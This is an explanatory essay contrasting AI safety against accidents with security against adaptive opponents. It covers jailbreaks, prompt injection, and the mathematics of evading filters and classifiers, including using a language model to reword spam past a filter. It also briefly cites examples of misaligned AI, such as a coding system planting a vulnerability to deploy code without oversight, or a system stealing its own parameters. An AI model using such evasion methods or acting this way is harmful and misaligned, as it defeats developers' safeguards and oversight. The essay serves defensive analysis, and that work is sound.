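# Why AI safety measures fail differently with and without an adaptive opponent

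## Harm with an opponent and harm without one

An AI safety measure is anything that a developer or operator adds to an AI system to make harm less likely, such as training a chatbot to decline certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Sometimes a person wants the harm to happen, notices what the measure blocks and tries something else. Often there is no such person, as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice and a patient acts on it. Older industries call the first problem security and the second safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) gives the example of aviation, where security means passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors, while safety means building standards and operating procedures. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both, and a lot of writing on AI uses "safety" in the same way. The distinction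 matters because measures that stop accidents often can't stop people who intend harm, and there is a good deal of evidence for this, much of it from fields older than AI.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The classic statement of the problem comes from cryptography. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, is about protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which, for example, a cash machine and a bank establish each other's identity. A protocol has perhaps five messages, yet a flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped design, for seventeen. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the presence of an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compared writing for such a network to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment",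 which they called Satan's computer. They called the ordinary machine, where things go wrong through bad luck and bad code, Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, restates the contrast and adds that the adversary tries to make things fail "again and again". Unlike a random fault, an adversary who fails against a program today may well be more likely to succeed tomorrow.

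Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to pay out limited sums overnight, while the mainframe was busy. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. This design works well enough when a customer mistypes, but a criminal with access to a card-encoding machine worked out that he could use his own PIN to get into other people's accounts without breaking the encryption. He taught the trick to other criminals, and after at least two trials and some bad publicity, the bank switched to fully online processing. The teaching matters as much as the trick because it let many people exploit a flaw that only one of them had to find.

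Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give an even smaller example in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. A sender can attach a checksum to a message, which is a short number calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the two numbers differ, noise on the line has garbled something. A forger can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so to stop forgers the sender needs a calculation that depends on a secret key. A high detection rate on a million noisy lines therefore doesn't show how well the checksum works against forgers. Qi and colleagues make the same point about rare failures. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

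### Intent, adaptation and severity

An *adaptive opponent* is someone or something that observes a safety measure and changes its behaviour to get past it. With chatbots, the opponent usually wants a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. After a failed attempt, the attacker rewrites the prompt or tries another framing and gradually finds the defence's limits, while the defence typically stays the same and retains nothing from the attempt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two automated attacks of this sort against fixed defences, and the defences failed. A *universal jailbreak*, the closest equivalent in AI to the card trick, is one that people can reuse and that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

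Definitions of an adversary more often depend on intent. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Introduction to Secure Systems* counts anyone who breaks in on purpose, whether to steal, to blackmail a company, for fun or fame, or just to test the system. Lin and colleagues also use intent to separate safety from security. Intent is a sensible test for a court but a poor guide to whether a measure will hold. A man who asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour, gets a refusal and closes the window intends serious harm, but he has not adapted. The refusal stopped him, though ten minutes of rewording might have got around it.

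Many people adapt without meaning any harm. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) draws on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models and defines what they do as a "limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual" activity. Qi and colleagues mention a grey area of casual users who give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, citing the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Other users rephrase an innocent question after a refusal to make their harmless purpose clearer, a behaviour that *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates. In a log of the conversation, their second attempt can look a lot like an attacker's, so rewording is weak evidence of bad intent. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that users either escalate or stop when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for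 word, so developers may be causing some of the persistence they see.

The severity of harm is a separate question from whether there is an adaptive opponent. Pirates kept finding new ways to break satellite television decoders, and according to Anderson and Needham the attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds, but nobody died. A self-driving car can kill someone even when no attacker is involved.

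A broader term is useful when it is hard to identify an opponent. *Optimization pressure* is repeated search for, or selection of, whatever gets past a measure, whether by a person, a market, a training process or a model. It is always present with an adaptive opponent but can also arise without one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) traces it through three ordinary steps in building AI systems: training a model, picking the best-scoring of several candidate answers, and searching for a better prompt. If the score has a flaw, these steps tend to favour outputs that exploit it, for largely statistical reasons, even if nobody wants to cheat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a monitor can become unreliable in this way if developers optimize a system using the monitor's scores.

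### The measures, and how to count their failures

*Refusal training* uses example answers and human ratings to train a model to decline certain requests. A model that learns to refuse too broadly, and so declines harmless requests, shows *over-refusal*. A *safety classifier* labels inputs or outputs as harmful and can block them. It is either a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. In *data filtering*, the developer removes material on a dangerous subject, such as virology papers, from the training data so that the model is less likely to learn it. Filtering is especially appealing for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, because retraining can also remove a model's refusals.

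*Account checks* restrict customers' access without changing the model. The operator limits the riskiest functions to vetted users, or closes the accounts of users whose requests repeatedly set off alarms. Closing an account may only cause *displacement*, in which attackers move to another method, target or provider. Account checks also do little about *prompt injection*, because the account holder is the victim. A third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, to turn the system against its user.

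A measure that sorts cases into harmful and harmless can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless case that the measure blocks or flags, and a *missed case* is a harmful one that gets through. How much false positives matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives an example. Suppose 1% of the connections to a network are attacks, and a detector classifies both attacks and legitimate connections with 90% accuracy. Out of 10,000 connections, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 legitimate connections, so 990 of the 1,080 alarms, about 92%, are false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued on these grounds that the false alarm rate is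 the limiting factor for such systems, contrary to what people in the field had thought. According to the slides, people also ignore the detector or switch it off after enough false alarms.

The example treats the ten missed attacks as a fixed 10%, which is reasonable for accidents. But an opponent who finds out what those ten had in common can make the next hundred attacks resemble them. The detector would then miss a larger share, even though it hasn't changed.

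It therefore matters a great deal how the 90% figure was measured. A *static test* uses a fixed set of examples, collected before the measure was built or without regard to it. In an *adaptive test*, the attacker knows or probes the measure and adjusts to it. Both can produce an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker obtains the harmful result, but the two rates for the same defence can differ widely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust on a fixed set, once they optimized against the defence actually in use. The paper therefore tests with adversaries who know the defences they face, and it names the one defence for which the budget did not allow an adaptive attack.

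### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

A widely used way of dividing up the ground comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the risks from AI by what drives them, on the reasoning that different drivers call for different countermeasures. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; they have in mind a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

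- **Misuse**: the user is the adversary. A hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment**: the AI is the adversary. It knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong and that human overseers will accept.
- **Mistakes**: the world is complex. An AI system running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance.
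- **Structural risks**: incentives and culture do the damage. Many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The structural area has an earlier source. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that the usual split between misuse and accident is based only on the last step before the harm. Their example, which involved no attacker, is the Uber test car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that false positives from an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking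 of cutting the unit.

Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters, which would be both misalignment and misuse. A bigger problem for predicting which measures will hold is that the areas sort harms largely by intent and knowledge, neither of which determines who adapts. Misuse includes the poisoner who closed the window. Misalignment includes lending software biased against minority applicants and chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks, because Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of what a model "knows", which includes tendencies absorbed in training. It also includes their imagined coding system that plants a vulnerability so that it can later deploy code without oversight. Of these examples, only the coding system behaves like an adaptive opponent.

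### Whether a measure carries over

Shah and colleagues are fairly confident that defences against adversaries should also be sufficient to prevent harm from mistakes, because such defences are designed to survive deliberate attack. The argument has some force for the harm they are writing about, which is on a scale that would hurt humanity as a whole. It is much weaker for everyday harm, because a defence can only catch the kinds of mistake it is designed to detect. Their own present-day example of a mistake is an AI system that took a joke for advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. A filter for weapons questions would not have caught that, however hard it was to jailbreak.

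Qi and colleagues defend AI safety measures despite being pessimistic about how well they withstand attackers. Jailbreaks easily get round refusal training, and filters on inputs and outputs have their own weaknesses. Qi and colleagues argue that the measures still reduce accidental harm, in reply to critics who sometimes take these weaknesses as proof that none of them work. They add that anyone who cares only about determined attackers may neglect protections against accidents that are easy to put in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes much the same view of monitoring and filtering, which it says can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are less dependable against attacks optimized to defeat them. Developers can also neglect security. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times,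 and none of the five referred to attacks on AI.

A code that detects forged messages also detects errors caused by noise, though it requires a shared key. With AI, much of the burden of stronger protection falls on users. When nobody is attacking, every request that a filter blocks as an attack is a false positive, and a developer who tightens the filter to stop a few determined attackers will usually block more harmless users too.

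## Why a low average error rate does not stop an opponent

A miss rate is an average over a set of harmful cases. When nobody is trying to get past a safety measure, that average is nearly all a developer needs, because multiplying it by the number of harmful cases gives the number that get through. An opponent can succeed more often than the average by trying again after a failure, or by choosing a case that the measure handles badly.

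### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and 10,000 harmful requests arrive from people who aren't trying to get past it. About 100 get through. If the developer halves the miss rate, about 50 get through, and the harm halves too.

Now suppose one person wants one harmful answer and keeps asking until it comes. Call the miss rate p. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, k tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is therefore

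1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this chance passes one half on the 69th try and 95% on the 299th. Halving p raises the two figures to 139 and 598. That doubles the attacker's work, but software can easily send a few hundred requests, and an attacker who keeps going that long still gets the same answer. To keep the chance of success to one half after 10,000 tries, the developer would need a miss rate of about 0.007%, or one in 14,400.

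One success may also serve many people, as it did when the bank-card thief taught his trick to others. If 1,000 people each try once on their own against a safety measure with a 1% miss rate, about ten succeed. If they instead share what they find, and a wording that works once works for everybody, then at the same miss rate somebody almost certainly succeeds and all 1,000 get what they want.

The formula fails when the tries aren't independent. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same input and blocks a message once, it will block all 69 copies. Or the 1% might come entirely from one unguarded topic in a hundred, so a person who needs an answer on any other topic will never get it. In both cases the formula overstates the danger. It understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, because p then rises from one try to the next. An operator who knows only the average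 can't tell which case applies.

Bans also change an attacker's chance of success. If the operator closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with one account has a chance of about 10%, but seven accounts bring it back to one half. Because the attacker needs new accounts to keep trying, the ban's value depends on how hard they are to open.

Each try may also cost money or carry a risk. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, work out when attacking pays. Let c be the cost of a try, R the reward for a success, F the penalty for a failure and s the chance of success. The expected gain from one try is sR − (1 − s)F − c, which is positive whenever

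s > (c + F) / (R + F)

If a try costs $1, a success earns $1,000 and failure carries no penalty, attacking pays at any success rate above 0.1%. A filter that stops 99% or even 99.5% of attempts falls far short of deterring this attacker. A penalty of $100 for each failure raises the threshold to about 9%, and either filter would then be enough. Samsinger and colleagues think the penalty is usually close to zero in practice because most attacks of this kind go unpunished, so a rational attacker with even a slight chance of success will attack.

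Stronger defence doesn't always discourage attackers, however. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled an attacker who decides how much effort to put in. Unlike a hurricane, this attacker can respond when the defender spends more, sometimes by doing less because attacking has become less profitable, and sometimes by working harder to make up for the worse odds.

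### The cheapest change that gets through

It usually makes more sense for an attacker to work out what the filter reacts to and change that than to send requests at random until one gets through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. They pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the data do not depend on what the data miner does. Some methods allow for data that change over time, but not for data that change because of the classifier.

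Each player has a payoff:

- **Classifier** gains from each correct verdict and loses from each wrong one, and pays for every feature it measures. The two kinds of error can carry different losses. In their spam tests, Dalvi and colleagues set the loss from blocking a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the loss from letting a spam email through.
- **Adversary** gains when a malicious message gets through, and pays for every alteration needed to get it there. Adversary can't alter innocent messages.

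Their Classifier starts out as naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that was then standard for spam filtering. It scores each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold. The best innocent-looking words take off 2 points each, and each added word costs the spammer 1 unit because it dilutes the sales pitch. The spammer can therefore get the message through by adding three words, at a cost of 3 units. Dalvi and colleagues call the lowest-cost version that gets through the *minimum cost camouflage*. If delivery is worth 20 units to the spammer, the figure they used in their tests, adding the words is well worth it. If delivery is worth only 2 units, the spammer leaves the message as it is and the filter blocks it.

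This calculation does not depend on the filter's error rate. Even a filter that blocks 99% of past spam is easy to beat if changing three words or fewer would get each of those messages past it.

Classifier can respond by adding up, for each innocent-looking message, the probabilities of all the malicious messages that Adversary would have turned into it. If the sum is large enough, the message is more likely to be camouflaged spam than honest mail. This worked well in the tests on spam, but only under the generous assumptions that each player knows the other's payoffs, nobody has tampered with the training data, and Adversary plans as if Classifier suspects nothing.

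Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with Adversary limited to adding words, and it never stabilized. Spammers add a set of innocent words, and after these turn up in spam, the retrained filter stops counting them as evidence that a message is legitimate. The spammers then drop them. Once the words appear mainly in legitimate mail again, the filter goes back to counting them as evidence, and spammers can use them again. Classifier's average payoff swung between two values, so its performance in one round was a poor guide to the next.

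Adversary knows everything about the filter in this game, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered unrealistic. Their attacker can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker has an ideal message in mind, say the one that would sell the most, and a cost function a(x) for how far any other message x falls short of it. Lowd and Meek define the *minimal adversarial cost* of a classifier as the lowest cost among all the messages that it lets through:

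minimal adversarial cost = the minimum of a(x) over all x that the classifier passes

A filter's minimal adversarial cost, meaning the least usefulness a spammer must give up to get a message through, is a much better guide than the miss rate to how the filter will hold up against an opponent. Two filters can both miss 1% of today's spam and have very different minimal adversarial costs. The first might pass a message almost as good as the spammer's ideal one, while the second passes only messages too garbled to sell anything.

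Lowd and Meek then asked how hard it is to find, by trial and error, a message that gets past a filter with few changes. This is fairly easy for linear filters, which add up fixed weights as naive Bayes does. A word has the same weight in every message, so what an attacker learns from one message applies to all the others. If the filter looks only at which words are present, and all changes count equally, an attacker can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages required grows only as a polynomial in the number of features, which is slow enough for a computer to handle. In their trial on spam filters, more than half of the searches that found a starting point came within 17% of the minimum.

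Some classifiers are harder to evade. Lowd and Meek imagine one that accepts only two of an enormous number of possible messages. An attacker who knows the less useful of the two can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. Such a filter would be unusable for an email service, though, because it would block almost all legitimate mail.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can find a gap in some classifiers without working out the whole rule. The paper covers classifiers for which either the blocked cases or the permitted cases form a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents. Mapping the boundary of such a region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding close to the smallest change that turns a blocked case into a permitted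 one takes only polynomially many queries when the size of a change is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the measure the paper mainly studied.

Both results apply to a filter that stays the same while the attacker probes it. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns would still be of any use if the operator retrained the filter often.

### Features that are costly to fake

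A designer who expects opponents should therefore try to make even the easiest way through hard. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies how to do this when the people being classified know the rule. It begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will do well, and the prediction would be good until parents heard about it and bought books just to raise the number. The paper stresses that such gaming need not be dishonest or against the rules.

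In their game, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant sees it and may then change some attributes at a cost. Jury's payoff is the share of cases that the rule gets right, judged by Contestant's original attributes. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any changes. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so Contestant will make changes that turn a rejection into an acceptance if they cost less than 2 units, but not if they cost more.

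Suppose the school rightly wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each book costs 0.05 units. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get a child in, but not 40, which would use up the whole 2 units. If the school announces that it requires 101 books, every home that started with 62 or more will qualify. If it announces 140, only homes that started with at least 101 will qualify, and the rule is accurate again. But a family with 101 books now has to buy 39 more to prove something that was already true. If books get cheaper, the school has to raise the requirement, and honest families have to buy even more. If books are free, any family can meet any requirement, and the number of books becomes useless, however well it once predicted success.

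A rule should therefore rest on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and gave the example of a message with a link to malware. The spammer can easily change the wording around the link, but removing the link defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, a chatbot user can easily reword a question to avoid a filter that reacts to alarming words. A filter that looks for dangerous content in the answer is harder to evade, because the attacker needs that content.

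The best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues have efficient methods for certain kinds of cost, including those like the price of extra books, where each state has a price that doesn't depend on how a person got there. For costs in general, they proved that even coming reasonably close to the best rule is computationally intractable, on the standard assumption that P does not equal NP. The designer also needs a rough idea of what each change costs the other side, though in the researchers' experiments the method still beat a standard classifier when the estimates were quite inaccurate.

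Many operators would rather keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues don't regard this as a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does. A defender can instead choose the rule at random, and that choice is harder to leak. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found that a defender facing a fully adaptive attacker must choose at random from a small set of thresholds. If the threshold were fixed and known, the attacker could stay just below it.

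This advice depends on their model's assumption that an attacker who is detected loses the chance to profit from later attacks. For example, a malicious app may make money before an app store removes it, but its owner is then exposed. If an attacker loses nothing when an attempt is blocked, randomness can make things worse, because the attacker can resend the same message until a lenient draw lets it through. The draws are independent, so the formula for repeated attempts applies exactly.

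### Two sites and one budget

So far the defender has had a single filter, but most defenders have several things to protect and not enough money. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best way to divide a budget against chance with the best way to divide it against an opponent. In the paper's model, each unit of money spent on a site reduces the potential damage there by a fixed amount.

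A budget of 35 units can be divided between two sites. Site A could suffer damage of 100, and each unit spent there reduces that damage by 1. Site B could suffer damage of 80, and each unit spent there reduces that damage by 2.

If a storm is equally likely to hit either site, the defender should spend everything on B, where the money does twice as much good. Damage at B falls to 10 and damage at A stays at 100, for an average of 55. But an opponent who can choose the site will hit A and cause damage of 100, the same as if the defender had spent nothing.

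Against an opponent, the defender should try to lower the worst outcome. The first 20 units go to A, which brings it down to B's level of 80. After that the defender has to lower both sites together, because otherwise the opponent picks the higher one. Lowering both to a level L takes 100 − L units at A and (80 − L)/2 units at B. With 35 units in total, L is 70, so A gets 30 units and B gets 5, even though each unit of money does twice as much at B.

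| Plan | Spent on A | Spent on B | Damage if A is hit | Damage if B is hit | Average, equal chance | Damage from an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 0 | 35 | 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| In proportion to potential damage | 19.4 | 15.6 | 80.6 | 48.9 | 64.7 | 80.6 |
| Equal damage | 30 | 5 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The middle row shows a proportional split because budgets are often divided that way. Golany and colleagues note that this practice matches neither the best plan against chance nor the best plan against an opponent. In this example, it does worse against chance than putting the whole budget on B, and worse against an opponent than equalizing the damage.

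*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) describes the general pattern, including cases with several kinds of resource. When there is only one kind and the threat is chance, there is a best plan that fully protects some sites, partly protects at most one and leaves the rest unprotected. When the threat is an opponent, the defender reduces the damage at every defended site to a common level and spends nothing on sites already below it. A third site with potential damage of 60 would get no money in the example, since an opponent can always do more damage elsewhere. The attacker in this model doesn't see the defences before choosing. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) covers two sites and an attacker who moves second, and the best plan is again to equalize the expected losses where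 the budget allows.

For an AI developer, the sites might be the languages that a filter has to handle. If the filter is very good in English and poor in another language, and most requests are in English, its average miss rate will be low. More work on English would lower the average further, but an attacker with a translation program would use the other language.

Defence can be just as worthwhile against an opponent as against random threats. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) compares random and deliberate attacks when a defender can protect only a few of many possible targets. Random attacks mostly hit unprotected targets, so the protection achieves little. Deliberate attackers do more damage because they choose the most valuable targets, but this also gives the defender a good idea of which ones to protect.

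### When the opponent is weak or absent

Planning for the worst case can waste effort if opponents are few or incompetent. In the two-site example, the equal-damage plan results in 15 more units of damage on average if the only threat is a storm, but 30 fewer if there is an opponent. The plan is therefore better when the chance that the threat is an opponent is above one third. Below that, the defender should put everything on B.

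Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made this comparison using estimated property losses for 47 American urban areas and a federal budget of $675 million. Their attacker either responds to the defences or, with some known probability, ignores them and strikes according to fixed odds. They compared a government that wrongly believes the attacker always responds with one that wrongly believes it never does. In their main cases, planning for a responsive attacker led to smaller losses as long as the chance of an unresponsive one was below 73%, and in some cases even when it was well above that. The threshold stayed above 58% when they varied the budget, but it fell below 50% in a few extreme cases. Underrating the attacker could add far more to the losses than overrating it, which usually added little.

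The set-up favors this result. In the main cases, the unresponsive attackers strike the most valuable cities with equal probability, and a government that expects a clever attacker will already be defending many of those cities. New York alone accounts for more than half of the estimated losses. Shan and Zhuang also take the budget as given, so their result concerns where to spend money, not how much.

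The objection is stronger when protection makes a system worse for ordinary users. Samsinger and colleagues looked at image classifiers hardened against *adversarial examples*, which are images with tiny changes that people may not notice but that make a classifier get them wrong. In one well-known case, hardening reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If all errors are equally bad, the hardened classifier is better only when more than about 17% of the images are adversarial, far more than most systems are likely to receive. But if a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same arithmetic would put the threshold at about 2%.

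Samsinger and colleagues base the operator's decision on the largest share of inputs that an attacker could control. The share of attacks seen so far may be much lower, perhaps because nobody has yet noticed how easy the classifier is to fool.

Dritsoula and colleagues object to the worst-case approach on different grounds. They consider it too pessimistic to assume, as many models do, that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A false alarm, for example, hurts the defender without helping the attacker. Attackers also want their attacks to stay profitable, which limits how far they will go to look innocent. In the equilibrium that Dritsoula and colleagues describe, attackers copy normal behaviour only within the range that is most profitable for them, and a defender who knows this range can concentrate on it.

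Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* offers a compromise between standard game theory and treating an attack like a random accident. The defender puts probabilities on what the attacker wants and knows, works out what such an attacker would do, and then chooses the defence with the best expected result. This avoids game theory's usual assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is hard to believe when terrorists try so hard to hide theirs. In the paper's example, the American government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It gives an 80% chance to a type of hijacker who can analyse the government's own decision, and 20% to a type whose reasoning it knows very little about.

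The probabilities are hard to estimate. Rios and Rios Insua recommend using the available intelligence, assuming as little as possible beyond it, and checking whether the decision changes when the guesses do. A company that runs a chatbot has more evidence than a government worried about hijackers because it can count the attacks it blocks every day, although that count leaves out the attacks that got through.

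## Spam and fraud: filtering messages and raising attackers' costs

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning systems to face adaptive opponents every day. Spammers can reword a message with almost no effort, but filters still keep most spam out of inboxes, largely because they no longer depend on wording alone. Spammers also need to collect payment, and around 2011 researchers, trademark owners and card companies found that the payments were easier to disrupt than the messages.

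### How a statistical filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter gets its word scores by counting how often each word occurs in a collection of spam and in a collection of legitimate mail. It then calculates the odds that a new message is spam:

odds of spam = (spam emails / legitimate emails) × r₁ × r₂ × …

For each word in the message, r is the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. (Words absent from the message also have ratios, but the example below omits them.) The method is called naive because it treats words as independent, although "credit" and "card" tend to appear together. Adding the logarithms of the ratios, which are the word scores, leads to the same classification as multiplying the ratios.

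Suppose 39% of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at about 0.65 to 1. A message contains "free", which is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "credit", which is five times as common. These two words raise the odds to 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. If the spammer adds "meeting", which is ten times as common in legitimate mail, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, or 57%.

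Whether the message gets through depends on how the operator weighs missed spam against blocked legitimate email. Say a correct verdict earns 1 point, a missed spam email loses 1 and a blocked legitimate email loses 10. Blocking an email instead of passing it then gains 2 points if it is spam and loses 11 if it is legitimate, so the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed 11/2, or 5.5 to 1. At that threshold, it blocks the original message and lets the altered one through.

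### What one added word does

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, measured the damage from such changes. They took 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each one contained. They trained a naive Bayes filter on three quarters of the emails, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Then they tested it on mail altered by a simulated spammer, who knew how likely the filter was to flag each version of a message. The spammer could add at most one word to each spam email and could not alter legitimate ones.

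On untouched mail, the filter judged 88.6% of emails correctly and missed 19% of the spam, according to Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. On altered mail, its accuracy fell to 76.1% and it missed half the spam. The damage varied a great deal from split to split, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for missed spam. The false positive rate stayed the same, since the spammer left legitimate mail alone. (Both papers print this rate as 68%, which must be a misprint, because the other figures imply about 6.5%.)

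With two added words, the filter missed 60% of the spam in the same collection and all of it in two others. Its accuracy in one of those two was still 80%, because most of the mail was legitimate. Other classifiers share this weakness of naive Bayes. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 work that used the same 4,601 emails, found an important loss of accuracy in logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest.

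Naveiro and colleagues also built a filter that allows for such changes, much as Dalvi and colleagues' Classifier does. Theirs uses estimates of the spammer's aims and beliefs rather than exact knowledge. It missed 17.7% of the altered spam and blocked only 1.9% of the legitimate mail, better than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Its accuracy stayed above 87% even when the simulated spammer departed from those estimates. A bigger limitation is that the filter's designers must specify what kinds of change to expect. If a spammer can add or remove any of n words, an email could have started out as any of 2ⁿ messages.

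Most operators retrain their filters on recent mail, which spammers can exploit. If they pad their messages with ordinary words and recipients mark these messages as spam, the retrained filter will count ordinary words as evidence of spam and may start blocking legitimate mail. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reviews early tests in which padding with random or common words worked against one open-source filter, SpamBayes, but CRM114 resisted it. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) suggests modelling the spam as a mixture of sources, so that the attack messages don't contaminate what the filter has learned from ordinary spam.

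### Signals that cost more to change than words

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught. The filter missed 9.4% of the reworded emails when they kept most of their original headers, which record details such as a message's route, and 73.7% when they kept only the basic headers. Replacing individual suspicious words with milder ones got at most 0.4% of the emails through.

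The emails were almost 20 years old and the filter ran on its default settings, so neither percentage is a good estimate for a modern inbox. The gap between them is more informative because it shows that rewording, which cost about 0.17 cents per email, worked well when the filter had little to use except the text, but much less well when it could also use the headers.

Spammers can forge headers too, so large email providers now require *authentication*. The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a record that lets the receiving provider check whether a message came from that domain. According to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*, Google requires this of anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more emails a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep their spam rate below 0.3%, a limit that 15 complaints about 5,000 emails would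 reach. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's own results of 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer in 2024.

A spammer can register a domain and authenticate it, so authentication doesn't prove that a sender is honest. But complaints then count against that domain, whatever the messages say. Getting thousands of recipients not to complain is much harder than rewording a message a thousand times, so the spammer has to keep buying new domains, which have no record of good behaviour.

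Filters also have to keep up with rapid change. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next, so a list of yesterday's files would miss most of today's. It applies its most thorough phishing checks, which delay messages, to fewer than one message in 2,000.

In *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Google says it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. The success rate is Google's figure for its own product. Even if it is right and holds for spam alone, up to 10,000 spam emails a minute could still be getting through, or about 14 million a day. There are also complaints about legitimate mail being marked as spam. Google says that retailers, nonprofit organizations and political groups sometimes ask how it classifies their bulk mail.

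### AI-written spam in 2025 and 2026

Spammers now use AI to write a large share of their messages. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails detected by the security company Barracuda. They calibrated their AI-text detectors on emails that people almost certainly wrote, because they were sent before ChatGPT's release. They conservatively estimate that in April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the *business email compromise* messages, in which a fraudster poses as, say, a colleague or supplier to obtain money. The sample includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so it can't show whether AI-written ones get through more often.

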